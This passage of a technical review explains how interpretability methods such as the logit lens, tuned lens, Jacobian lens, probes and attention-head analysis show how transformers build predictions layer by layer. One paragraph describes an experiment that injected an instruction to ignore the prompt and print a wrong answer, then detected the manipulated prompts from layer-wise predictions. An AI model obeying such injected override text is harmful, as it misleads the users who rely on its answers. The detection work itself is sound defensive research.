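GPT-2 comes close to this pattern. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL 330 English idioms without their last word and applied the logit lens after each of its 48 layers. They recorded the negative logarithm of the probability the lens gave the missing word. The median fell almost monotonically through the network, both for idioms the model completed correctly and for those it got wrong. This is a stricter test than distance from the model's own output, because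 the target is the true word. However, it covers one small model and one kind of text, and a falling median doesn't mean that the value falls for every idiom, since different idioms can be the median at different layers.

Brothers and colleagues also suggest that the speed of convergence indicates how certain the model is. But their main test uses only the last layer, so it doesn't measure how quickly predictions converge in earlier layers. In that test, the probability of the model's top word separated correct from incorrect completions well (an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

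Individual paths can look quite different. In an early demonstration on GPT-2, the text repeated a phrase that had earlier been followed by "plasma". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the logit lens ranked the word low until the very last layers. Either the model retrieved the word late, or it represented it earlier in a form that the lens can't decode.

### When the lens misreads a vector

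Now suppose the toy network stores its middle vector in coordinates turned by 90 degrees, so that $(1,1)$ becomes $(-1,1)$. Its later layers have different weights to match, and the final output stays the same. The logit lens now gives 0.47 each to "stone" and "bird" and only 0.06 to "one". It makes "bird" look like a leading candidate, although the computation hasn't made "bird" any more likely. A matrix that turns the vector back corrects the reading:

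$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A single layer would need an update 1.4 times as long as the vector to make such a turn. Twenty layers could share the turn, each with an update 8% as long as the vector. So even a network that takes small steps can have early vectors that the logit lens misreads.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* documents this kind of drift in Pythia 12B. The team compared layers by their covariance matrices, which describe how the coordinates vary together across texts. Two coordinates with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Without them, the matrices become steadily less similar the farther apart the layers are. The last layer often differs sharply from those before it, which is a problem for a method that decodes every vector in the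 last layer's coordinates.

Setting the later updates to zero causes a separate problem when those updates have a large average that hardly depends on the text. The final normalisation and the unembedding have adapted to that average, so leaving it out gives them a vector unlike any they receive in normal use.

The lens fails badly in some models. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a variant that also runs the model's last layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token. The lens may be accurately decoding a vector that still resembles that token, but the result isn't a plausible prediction of the next one.

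The team also measured the lens's bias. They averaged the final layer's probabilities over many positions, did the same for the lens at each layer, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. At 4 bits, the lens assigns the words that the final layer predicts probabilities 16 times lower than the final layer does, taking the geometric mean. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest Pythia model in the comparison, with 160 million parameters, differ from those of Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

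Such a bias makes it hard to interpret the path as a prediction being revised in light of the text. If the lens underrates "the" at layer 10 in every text, we can predict the later rise of "the" without seeing the text. That rise reflects a mismatch between the lens and the layer, and need not reflect any computation specific to this sentence.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a learned affine map to the logit lens:

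$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

Each layer has its own $d \times d$ matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$, learned while the model's weights stay fixed. The vector can stand in for the average of the remaining updates. *Tuned Lens*, the documentation of the accompanying software, gives rotation, shifting and stretching between layers as the reasons for learning the map.

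To find the map, the team minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{final}} \,\|\, p_l)\right]$$

over a large collection of texts, where $p_{\mathrm{final}}$ is the model's output and $p_l$ the output of the lens. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the correct next token, so the map has no incentive to learn facts that the model doesn't know. Each map started as the identity, which makes it a plain logit lens, and changed over 250 training steps on about 66 million tokens in total.

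The tuned lens has much less bias than the logit lens, largely because of how it is trained. Training minimises the average divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones, and the divergence between the two averaged distributions can't exceed that average. More importantly, the tuned lens predicts text better. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, its perplexity was lower than the logit lens's at every depth and tended to fall from each layer to the next. This is some of the main evidence that predictions improve through the layers, and it contrasts with the turnpike pattern that Isobe and colleagues derived, in which most layers would contribute almost nothing. GPT-Neo would have seemed much closer to that pattern if it had been examined with the logit lens alone.

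But perplexity averages over many positions, and an average can fall smoothly even if no single prediction does. Suppose that at every position, the surprise at the correct token drops from 10 bits to 2 in one layer, and that the drop is equally likely to happen at any of 32 layers. The average then falls by a quarter of a bit per layer, although each prediction jumps once and otherwise stays the same. We would need to measure how much the surprise changes at individual positions in each layer to distinguish this from gradual improvement.

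The team defined a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top guess stops changing, and compared it with the training step after which the model's answer to that prompt stopped changing. In Pythia 12B, the two had a positive rank correlation on all 11 tasks, from 0.16 to 0.66, so questions that the model learned late in training also tend to need more layers to settle. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two of the tasks, so the choice of lens affects this comparison.

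A lens trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers too. In Pythia 12B, using a nearby layer's lens raised the loss only modestly. The increase was larger when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between the increase and their similarity was $-0.78$). It was also larger when a lens was trained on a layer with the extreme coordinates and tested on a layer without them than in the reverse case.

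These results support a weaker version of the claim that the layers share stable coordinates. Directions mostly keep their meaning from one layer to the next, but small changes accumulate, so early and late layers can need different decoders. Fine-tuning seems to change the coordinates only slightly. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of additional divergence from the model's output.

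### Reading a prediction or computing one

A trained decoder learns to produce the final answer from whatever the vector contains, so it may do work that the model itself does only in later layers.

A lens could show an answer before the model has computed it. In "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", for example, attention might bring "Eiffel Tower" and "city" into the vector at "of" by layer 8, while the model retrieves "Paris" only at layer 20. A lens for layer 8 could learn that the "Eiffel Tower" direction should raise the logits of both "Paris" and "France", and that the "city" direction should raise those of all cities. Adding these contributions would put "Paris" first at layer 8.

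The embedding is an even clearer case, because a tuned lens on it can learn which tokens often follow each other, as Elhage and colleagues' transformer without layers does. The lens would then output a sensible guess before any layer has run.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, similarly objects that aligning each layer with the final output may hide intermediate steps and make the decoded prediction resemble the final one. It also cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. According to the survey, both lenses show what someone can recover from a vector, but neither shows by itself what later layers use.

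The team behind the tuned lens anticipated part of this objection and ran two causal tests. In the first, they asked whether the model depends on the same directions in the vector as the lens. To erase a direction $v$, they replaced the vector's component along it with the average value over the data. The influence of $v$ on a function $f$ is then

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(h \text{ with } v \text{ erased})\big)\right].$$

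They searched for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They then erased each direction in the model itself and ran the remaining layers.

After layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model's output. None of the directions tested mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. Directions that the lens barely used did matter somewhat to the model, since erasing any of them changed its output by at least 0.002 bits. This makes sense if a token's vector also supplies information that other positions need.

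The second test checks whether the lens and the model respond similarly to the same change. At each layer of Pythia 160M, the team took the ten most influential directions and replaced the vector's components along them with those from another, randomly chosen text. They then compared the resulting changes in log-probability for the lens and the final output, using a cosine that gives less weight to rare words. A positive value means both predictions moved in broadly the same direction. Agreement was greater in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat greater for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

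These tests rule out a lens that relies on accidental features the model ignores, which is a real danger with trained decoders, but not a lens that does the later layers' computation itself. In the Eiffel Tower example, erasing the "Eiffel Tower" direction at layer 8 would lower the lens's probability of "Paris", and also the model's, because layer 20 needs that direction to retrieve the answer. The lens would pass both tests even though the layer 8 vector contained no prediction of "Paris".

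One way to avoid training on the answers is to use the model's own derivatives. The Jacobian lens, which Barez and colleagues describe as an alternative, multiplies the vector by

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final}}^{t'}}{\partial h_l^{t}}\right]$$

before the final normalisation and unembedding. The derivative measures how a small change in the vector at position $t$ would change the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$, and the lens averages it over many prompts and positions. If the later layers added nothing, the derivative at the vector's own position would be the identity, as in the logit lens. The words it shows are the ones that the vector tends to promote through the layers that follow.

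According to the survey, the Jacobian lens is most informative at roughly 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its readings are noisy in earlier layers and close to the model's output in later ones. The average includes later positions, so a word may appear because the model will use it later in the text. This makes the lens useful for finding intermediate results, but less suitable for testing whether the next-token prediction improves at every layer.

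### Frequent words first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to examine the early predictions. They gave GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B Wikipedia passages that broke off at random points, and recorded the top prediction after each layer. They also sorted the vocabulary by frequency, and the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

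After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among these ten tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of the early guesses at frequent words had changed by the last layer, as had nearly all guesses at words outside the thousand most frequent. Across models, roughly 60% to 80% of early top guesses had changed by the final layer. In what Gupta and colleagues call "Guess-then-Refine", the model guesses common words when it has little context available, and later layers replace them with words that fit.

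But the guesses may come from the lens rather than the model. If a vector contained no information about the next token, the lens could minimise its loss by always outputting the average of the model's predictions, with common words at the top. "The" would then dominate the early layers only because the lens could extract little information from their vectors.

Gupta and colleagues argue against this explanation. All the lenses have the same loss, so they expect an artefact of training to affect every layer, yet frequent words dominate only in the early ones. However, a lens would need to fall back on averages only where the vector contains little information, so the artefact explanation also predicts the effect only in early layers. Gupta and colleagues also show that each word's average probability in the lens matches its average in the final output, but a lens that ignored the vector completely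 could also pass that test.

In a more informative experiment, Gupta and colleagues retrained the tuned lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, which made it about as influential as a much rarer word. In Pythia 6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top guess in early layers. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on how often the lens trained on that word. But the lens applies the same map to every word, and the other frequent words kept their full weight, so training on them could also have raised "the". The logit lens, which isn't trained, gives the opposite result, with rare words making up most of the early top guesses. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the logit lens's failure in early layers, but that leaves the finding dependent on the tuned lens.

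Even if the early guesses are real, replacing them may not count as refinement. Gupta and colleagues define refinement as the share of top guesses at a layer that differ from the final prediction. By that definition, a network that discarded its first guess and started again would refine as much as possible. The original hypothesis of Greff and colleagues is stronger because it requires later blocks to improve an estimate of the same thing.

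We can't tell which of these happened from the top guess alone. Suppose that "the" starts with a probability of 5% and "stone" with 0.01%, and that they end at 1% and 70%. The log odds of "stone" against "the" rise from $-6.2$ to $4.2$. If 32 layers contribute equally, each adds only 0.33, yet the top guess switches from "the" to "stone" after 19 layers. Or one layer could have retrieved "stone" and supplied almost the whole increase. Both networks would have the same flip rate at the first layer.

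Replacing a common word with a rare one can be refinement if the probabilities shift gradually as context accumulates. "Refinement" is a poor name for a sudden retrieval that does not depend on the earlier guess. The flip rates show that early top guesses are provisional, but not which of these processes replaces them.

In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it at around layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more depth for harder predictions. But the frequency effect partly explains this result too. If the early top guess is usually a common word whatever the context, common words will often be right early by default.

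Their results on facts are harder to explain in this way. When the correct answer had three tokens, the first reached the top rank at around layer 27 in Pythia 6.9B, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. The pattern fits the idea that the model needs fewer layers when the context makes the next token easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City", though a tuned lens could also learn such common continuations itself.

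For questions with fixed answers, the decoded predictions go through two phases. The valid options, such as A to D, rise to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the later layers choose between them. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Pythia 6.9B's top choice switched repeatedly during the second phase. On a sentiment task, the average ranking favoured "positive" until the last layer, so the predictions don't appear to progress steadily towards one answer on either task.

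Gupta and colleagues checked the two phases without the lens. They copied the vector at the answer position of a sentiment question into the same position and layer while the model processed an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D after a swap in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap in the later layers. For three of the models, the layer where the answers changed matched the layer where the tuned lens first ranked only valid options at the top.

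This agreement is some evidence that the lens doesn't work far ahead of the model. If it did, the valid options should have appeared in the lens well before the vector could determine the type of answer. The agreement didn't hold for Llama 3 8B, where the lens's top choices included "neutral", which wasn't an option. The test also covers only the type of answer, so it doesn't show when the model settles on A rather than B.

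### When later layers make the answer worse

A prediction can move closer to the model's final output while moving away from the correct answer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models questions preceded by worked examples with either correct answers or incorrect ones, such as cheerful film reviews labelled "negative". Predictions decoded from early layers were similar in both cases. They diverged sharply at what Halawi et al. call a critical layer, after which accuracy with the incorrect examples fell progressively.

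Halawi and colleagues traced part of the decline to attention heads in late layers that attend to the earlier examples and copy their false answers. Removing these heads reduced the decline, which shows that they contribute to it and that it is not solely an artefact of decoding.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* extends the result to BLOOM 560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo, for which the logit lens works too poorly. On SICK, a set of questions about how two sentences relate, accuracy with incorrect examples peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to the level of random guessing by the last layer.

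Whether this contradicts iterative refinement depends on what the layers are supposed to improve. Language models learn to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong labels may be another wrong label. A late head that copies the pattern could therefore lower the training loss while making the answer false. The finding refutes the idea that later layers always bring the prediction closer to the truth, but it doesn't show that they move it away from the model's final output.

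The same paper tests whether abnormal prompts produce abnormal paths. The team added an instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer, then recorded the probability of each option at every layer of Pythia 12B. On five of nine tasks, an outlier detector trained only on normal paths identified the manipulated prompts almost perfectly. But a simpler method that used only the middle layer's vector did just as well on those five tasks, so detecting the manipulation there didn't require following the path through the layers.

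A letter-counting task poses a more direct challenge, because the late layers seem to undo correct work. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, and most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet in most layers, trained probes could read the correct count from the vectors at the end of the word more than 80% of the time.

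Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 questions that each model got wrong. At every layer, they measured how much more probable the model's final, wrong count was than the correct one. This gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 4% of the shift in probability to the feed-forward block in the second-to-last layer, 9% to attention in the last layer and 8% to the last layer's feed-forward block. In LLaMA3.2-3B, the last feed-forward block accounts for nearly all of the effect, about 7.5%. They conclude that these components suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

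However, the gap is a doubtful measure of suppression. Suppose the lens gives the wrong count a probability of 3% and the correct count 1% at a late layer, and the final probabilities are 60% and 20%. The gap has grown from 2 to 40 percentage points, but the correct count has become 20 times as likely as it was, and the wrong count is still three times as likely as the correct one. The last layers may only have lowered the probabilities of other words. Choosing only questions with wrong final answers also guarantees that the gap is positive at the end.

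The experiments on individual components provide better evidence. Datta and colleagues ran pairs of prompts with different correct counts, copied one component's output from the first run into the second, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the first prompt's answer. For one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, the copied output moved the preference away from that answer by about 10% to 15% of the original difference between the runs, as we would expect from a component that works against the correct answer. The logit-lens pattern also appeared in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

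Even so, a probe's success at the end of the word doesn't mean that the model ever predicted the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Some failures may therefore occur because the count never fully reaches that position, rather than because the last layers suppress it.

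## Probes and traced computations: intermediate results that are not predictions

Datta and colleagues found the correct letter count with a probe rather than a lens. A lens shows which words a vector promotes, and the number of r's in "strawberry" is not a likely next word after it. A probe can test for any property that researchers can label, including intermediate results that the model never outputs.

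### How a probe works, and how it can mislead

To train a probe, researchers run many inputs through the model and save one position's vector $h$ at a chosen layer. They give each vector a label, such as the correct count, and fit a simple function that predicts the label from the vector while the model's own weights stay fixed. If the label is a number, the function is usually a linear regression, with weights $w$ and an offset $b$ fitted to bring $w \cdot h + b$ as close to the label as possible. Its score, $R^2$, is 1 if it predicts every label exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. Repeating the fit at every layer shows where the property becomes easy to read.

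A high probe score can be misleading. With 4,096 numbers per vector, a linear regression can match 4,000 random labels exactly, so the probe has to be scored on inputs left out of the fit.

The probe may also compute part of the label itself. Suppose a vector contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is their product. The best linear guess from $a$ and $b$ then has an $R^2$ of 0.86, even though the network has not multiplied them. Fitting the same regression to the raw inputs shows how much of a score arises this way. Researchers can also train the probe on a copy of the network with random weights, because a random feed-forward block computes hundreds of arbitrary nonlinear functions of its input, which a linear probe can sometimes combine into a fair approximation of the label.

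Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is available. Later layers may not use the direction the probe reads, and testing whether they do requires an intervention.

### A readable quotient that the output ignores

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, applied these checks to a task with a known formula. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The prompt also gives the digit's position $D$, counted from the right and starting at zero, and the correct answer is

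$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the power $B^D$ is 16, the quotient $N/B^D$ is about 15.94, rounding down gives 15, and the remainder when 15 is divided by 16 is again 15. The transformers had 10 layers and vectors of 384 numbers. Three of them, trained from different random starts, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that they hadn't seen in training.

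The formula suggests that the network computes the power, then the quotient, then the digit, and the probes seemed to confirm this. At the position of $D$, which comes after $N$ and $B$ in the prompt, a probe read the power with an $R^2$ of 1.00 at layer 0 and the quotient with 0.96 at layer 2. The final digit was most readable in the last layer at the output, with 0.94. Regressions on the raw inputs reached only 0.25 for the power, 0.50 for the quotient and 0.33 for the digit. However, probes could also read the power and the quotient fairly well from the untrained copies. At the position of $D$, training closed 98% of the remaining gap for the power but never more than about a third of it for the quotient.

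Darade and Thorat then tested whether the output uses the quotient. The output positions can get it from the position of $D$ only through attention, so the team replaced the key and value vectors that the output reads there, in every layer, with those from another prompt. The quotient depends on $N$, $B$ and $D$, so if the output read it from this position, changing any of the three should change the answer. But when the other prompt differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, every answer stayed the same. When it differed only in $D$, 99.84% of the answers switched to the other prompt's answer. The output therefore uses $D$ from this position but does not use the quotient, even though a probe can read the quotient there almost perfectly.

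The timing doesn't match the probe results either. Blocking the output's attention to this position in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, although the quotient was still readable there. Blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%. A search for a smaller network inside the full one found that about 20% of the attention routes, counted separately in each layer, were enough for 93.4% accuracy. In this reduced network, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output by mostly separate routes and combine only at the output.

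Darade and Thorat don't claim that the network never computes the quotient, because they did not analyze what happens at the output positions. They suggest that an unused quotient could be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation useful at the output may also run elsewhere. Probes alone would have supported the wrong account of this route, but these are small networks trained for one task, and we can't infer from them how often large language models carry unused results.

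### Where probes and lenses disagree

A probe can also read the final answer at an earlier layer than a lens can. TabPFN is a transformer that takes labeled table rows and a new row, and predicts the new row's label without changing its weights. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave it tables whose labels followed simple formulas such as $z = ab + c$. A linear probe could read $z$ from layer 5, while the logit lens reached the true answer only around layer 8. The team concludes that TabPFN solves such problems early, then takes several more layers to put the solution in the form the output requires.

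However, the probe may be doing the last step. By layer 5, the team's probes could also read $ab$ and $c$ from the vector that produces the answer. If $u \cdot h = ab$ and $v \cdot h = c$ for two directions $u$ and $v$, then

$$(u + v) \cdot h = ab + c,$$

so a linear probe can read the sum even if the network hasn't added anything yet. TabPFN might do the addition between layers 5 and 8, in which case the lens would be right about when the answer appears. Reading the product is better evidence that the network has computed something, because multiplication isn't linear, although the range of the inputs matters here as it did in the example of $a$ and $b$ above. Changing the product inside the vector would show whether the answer depends on it.

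The team also used probes to look for the coefficients in $z = \alpha x + \beta y$. When each pair of coefficients had its own table, the probes did poorly even on their training data. They succeeded when all pairs shared one table with an extra column that identified the pair, but the team acknowledges that these probes probably recognised which pair applied instead of reading the coefficients themselves.

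In other cases a lens misses information because it has nothing to do with the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed models that accept images artificial scenes with three to ten objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere?", to be answered in one word. They trained probes to recover details of the scene from the full vector at the best layer, from the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and from the model's final scores. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

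| What the probe reads | Colour of the object (accuracy) | Shape (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector, best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, "yes" and "no" at all layers | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| Final "yes" and "no" only | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.78 |
| Final scores of many words | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.33 | 2.00 |

The fourth row uses as many numbers as the second. Some of the difference between the first two rows arises because the full vector contains thousands of numbers and the lens readings only a few dozen. But the vector still contains far more about the scene than a yes-or-no answer requires, so describing it as a draft of that answer omits most of its content.

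The fourth row also shows that probes can still read irrelevant details from the final scores. Some questions mentioned the object's colour, but the probes could also recover properties that the question didn't mention. No layer comes after the final scores, so a detail that is readable only there can't contribute to the answer at that position.

### How much of a vector words can express

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) measures what share of the stream corresponds to words, mostly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses the Jacobian lens, which gives every word piece in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The team approximated each token vector by a weighted sum of a few of these directions, with no negative weights. In the middle layers, about 25 directions typically improved the approximation more than random directions did.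 Together, their advantage over the same number of random directions never exceeded 10% of the variation in the vectors.

This percentage depends on the maximum number of directions allowed. The vocabulary has more entries than the vector has dimensions, so a sum of enough word directions might reproduce almost any vector. The standard lens also has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. By this measure, though, most of the stream is not a short list of words, let alone candidates for the next word.

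Even the part that words can express may not be about the next token. The team told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" over a range of layers, and the correct continuation, "edly", replaced it only in the final layers. This lens also counts effects on later positions, so the earlier layers may have contained "edly" too. The example shows only that they contained something unrelated to it.

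The same study found words in the lens that the model wasn't using for its current task. The team gave the model a Spanish passage followed by a question, and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" in the question's vectors. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, even though "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in both tasks.

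The line-length test gave the opposite result. The model broke lines at about the right column while the lens showed almost no numbers, and swapping number directions didn't affect where the lines broke. When the model was asked for a line's length, number words did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer. The tests cover only eight passages for language and eleven for line length, but they show that a vocabulary readout can include information that a task doesn't use and omit information that it does use.

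### Induction heads

Some computations need their steps in a fixed order, and the best-known example takes only two attention heads. If a text begins "Maria Lopez arrived" and later reaches "Everyone greeted Maria", a model can predict "Lopez" by finding the earlier "Maria" and copying what followed it. The head that does the copying is called an induction head. Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in small transformers without feed-forward blocks, and Olsson and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, identified it as a main cause of learning from examples in the prompt.

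The difficulty is that attention at the second "Maria" has to find "Lopez", and nothing in the embedding of "Lopez" indicates that "Maria" came before it. A head in an earlier layer supplies this information. At every position it attends to the previous token and adds a copy of that token's embedding, in a separate part of the stream. Write $e(x_i)$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $P$ for the matrix that moves the copy into its own part. Leaving out normalisation and everything else in the stream, the vector is now

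$$h_i = e(x_i) + P\,e(x_{i-1}).$$

At "Lopez", it now also records that the previous token was "Maria".

The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with these copies. Its score for position $i$, seen from the current position $t$, is

$$s_{ti} = e(x_t)^{\top} M P\, e(x_{i-1}),$$

where $M$ combines its query and key matrices and reads only the copied part. If $MP$ is a multiple $c$ of the identity and the embeddings are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the score is $c$ wherever the previous token matches the current one and zero everywhere else. With $c = 10$ and a single match among 1,000 positions, the softmax puts about 96% of the attention on "Lopez". The head then copies $e(x_i)$, the embedding of "Lopez", to the current position in a form that raises the word's logit.

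If the two layers changed places, the induction head would run before the copies exist. All its scores would be zero, each of the 1,000 positions would receive 0.1% of the attention, and the head would output an average of the whole text. Putting both heads in one layer would also fail, because they would run in parallel.

Both heads only add to the stream, so the additive formula holds. The other parts of the refinement picture fit less well. The first head's update at "Lopez" does not improve the prediction there, which should be "arrived", and becomes useful only when "Maria" appears again. At the second "Maria", the prediction can jump as soon as the induction head runs. This may have happened in the early logit-lens demonstration, where "plasma" completed a repeated phrase but ranked low until the last layers.

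### Finding Texas before Austin

Large language models also combine facts in a fixed order. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, made up of 30 million features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to a single recognisable concept. They then traced, one prompt at a time, how the active features influence each other and the output, keeping the original attention weights fixed.

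In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The team tested this by changing the features' contributions in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento". Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model has to represent Texas before it can use that representation to find Austin.

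The model also has a shortcut to "Austin" alongside the two steps, so even this prompt doesn't depend entirely on one chain. Lindsey and colleagues stress that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the examples they present are its successes, and that the substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly. They regard changes in the original model's answers as the most important confirmation, because some effects on features follow automatically from how they set up the interventions.

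A rhyming couplet gives a clearer case of a vector that is not a draft of the next token. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, where the next word is "His". Replacing them with a feature for "green" changed the probability of the last word only when the replacement was made at the line break. The team found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

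*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests two-step recall on more prompts. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, and "spider" appears in the Jacobian lens at intermediate layers. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5.

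The team compared exchanging the animals with exchanging the answers themselves. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the spider direction changed the answer only because it contained some of the direction for "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

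The team also built a direction for each intermediate fact without the lens, by averaging vectors from prompts that imply the same fact in different ways. Word directions accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation in these averages. Swapping just that part changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. When the team prevented the remainder from restoring the word directions in later layers, the success rate for swapping it fell to 6%. A small part of a vector can therefore have a large effect on the answer, so the 10% limit on what words can express is a poor measure of that part's importance.

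For the sum $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens shows the order in which the results appear. In Opus 4.5, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 all begin to rise in rank after the first third of the network, but 21 reaches the top rank first. 42 follows after roughly another 8% of the depth, and 49 gets there only in the final layers. Interventions at these depths confirmed the order. A layer that moved the vector from 21 to 42 would be carrying out a step of the calculation rather than correcting an estimate of the answer, because 21 and 42 are not rough versions of 49.

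These results are evidence against the idea that layers are interchangeable, but mainly for layers that are far apart. If the model identifies the animal many layers before it recalls the number of legs, swapping two neighbouring layers in between might change very little. Many predictions may not need such intermediate steps. When the team removed the ten strongest word directions at each position over a range of layers, excluding those for likely next tokens, accuracy on two-step questions fell sharply. The prediction changed much less at most positions in ordinary text.

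### When the first fact arrives too late

If the second step depends on the first, a model can run out of suitable layers. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to find John Lennon before Yoko Ono. They started with 82,020 questions and removed those that a model could answer with part of the question missing, since these might not require both steps. They then compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could answer each step separately.

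To see where each name appears, they inserted a vector from the question into a different prompt, which asks the model to describe briefly whatever the vector represents, and let the model continue. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the middle name (such as "John Lennon") first appeared at layer 8.9 on average for correctly answered questions, at the end of the phrase that describes it (such as "the performer of Imagine"). The final answer first appeared at layer 13.5, at the end of the question. The method recovered the middle name in only 46% of these cases.

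This method may also find the intermediate result at earlier layers than those where the model computes it. A vector inserted near the start of the new prompt's forward pass goes through most of the network again. If the vector encodes only "the performer of 'Imagine'", those layers could retrieve "John Lennon" themselves. A lens has a similar problem when it computes an answer instead of reading it.

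On the questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong, the middle name appeared three layers later, at layer 11.9. This fits the idea that the first step finishes too late, but the results from the other five models support it less clearly. In three of them the delay was between 0.2 and 2.1 layers, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the name appeared slightly earlier on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right.

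Biran and colleagues therefore tested the explanation with an intervention called back-patching. They saved a vector at a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, so it passed through the layers in between a second time. Depending on the model and the position, this corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers.

These figures count a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right name. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right name, 39% of the failures would still count as corrected. The real attempts are far from independent, and the successes clustered in particular combinations of layers, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. But the percentages measure what could be achieved by choosing the best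 pair for each question after seeing the results, and Biran and colleagues say that the method isn't a practical way to answer questions.

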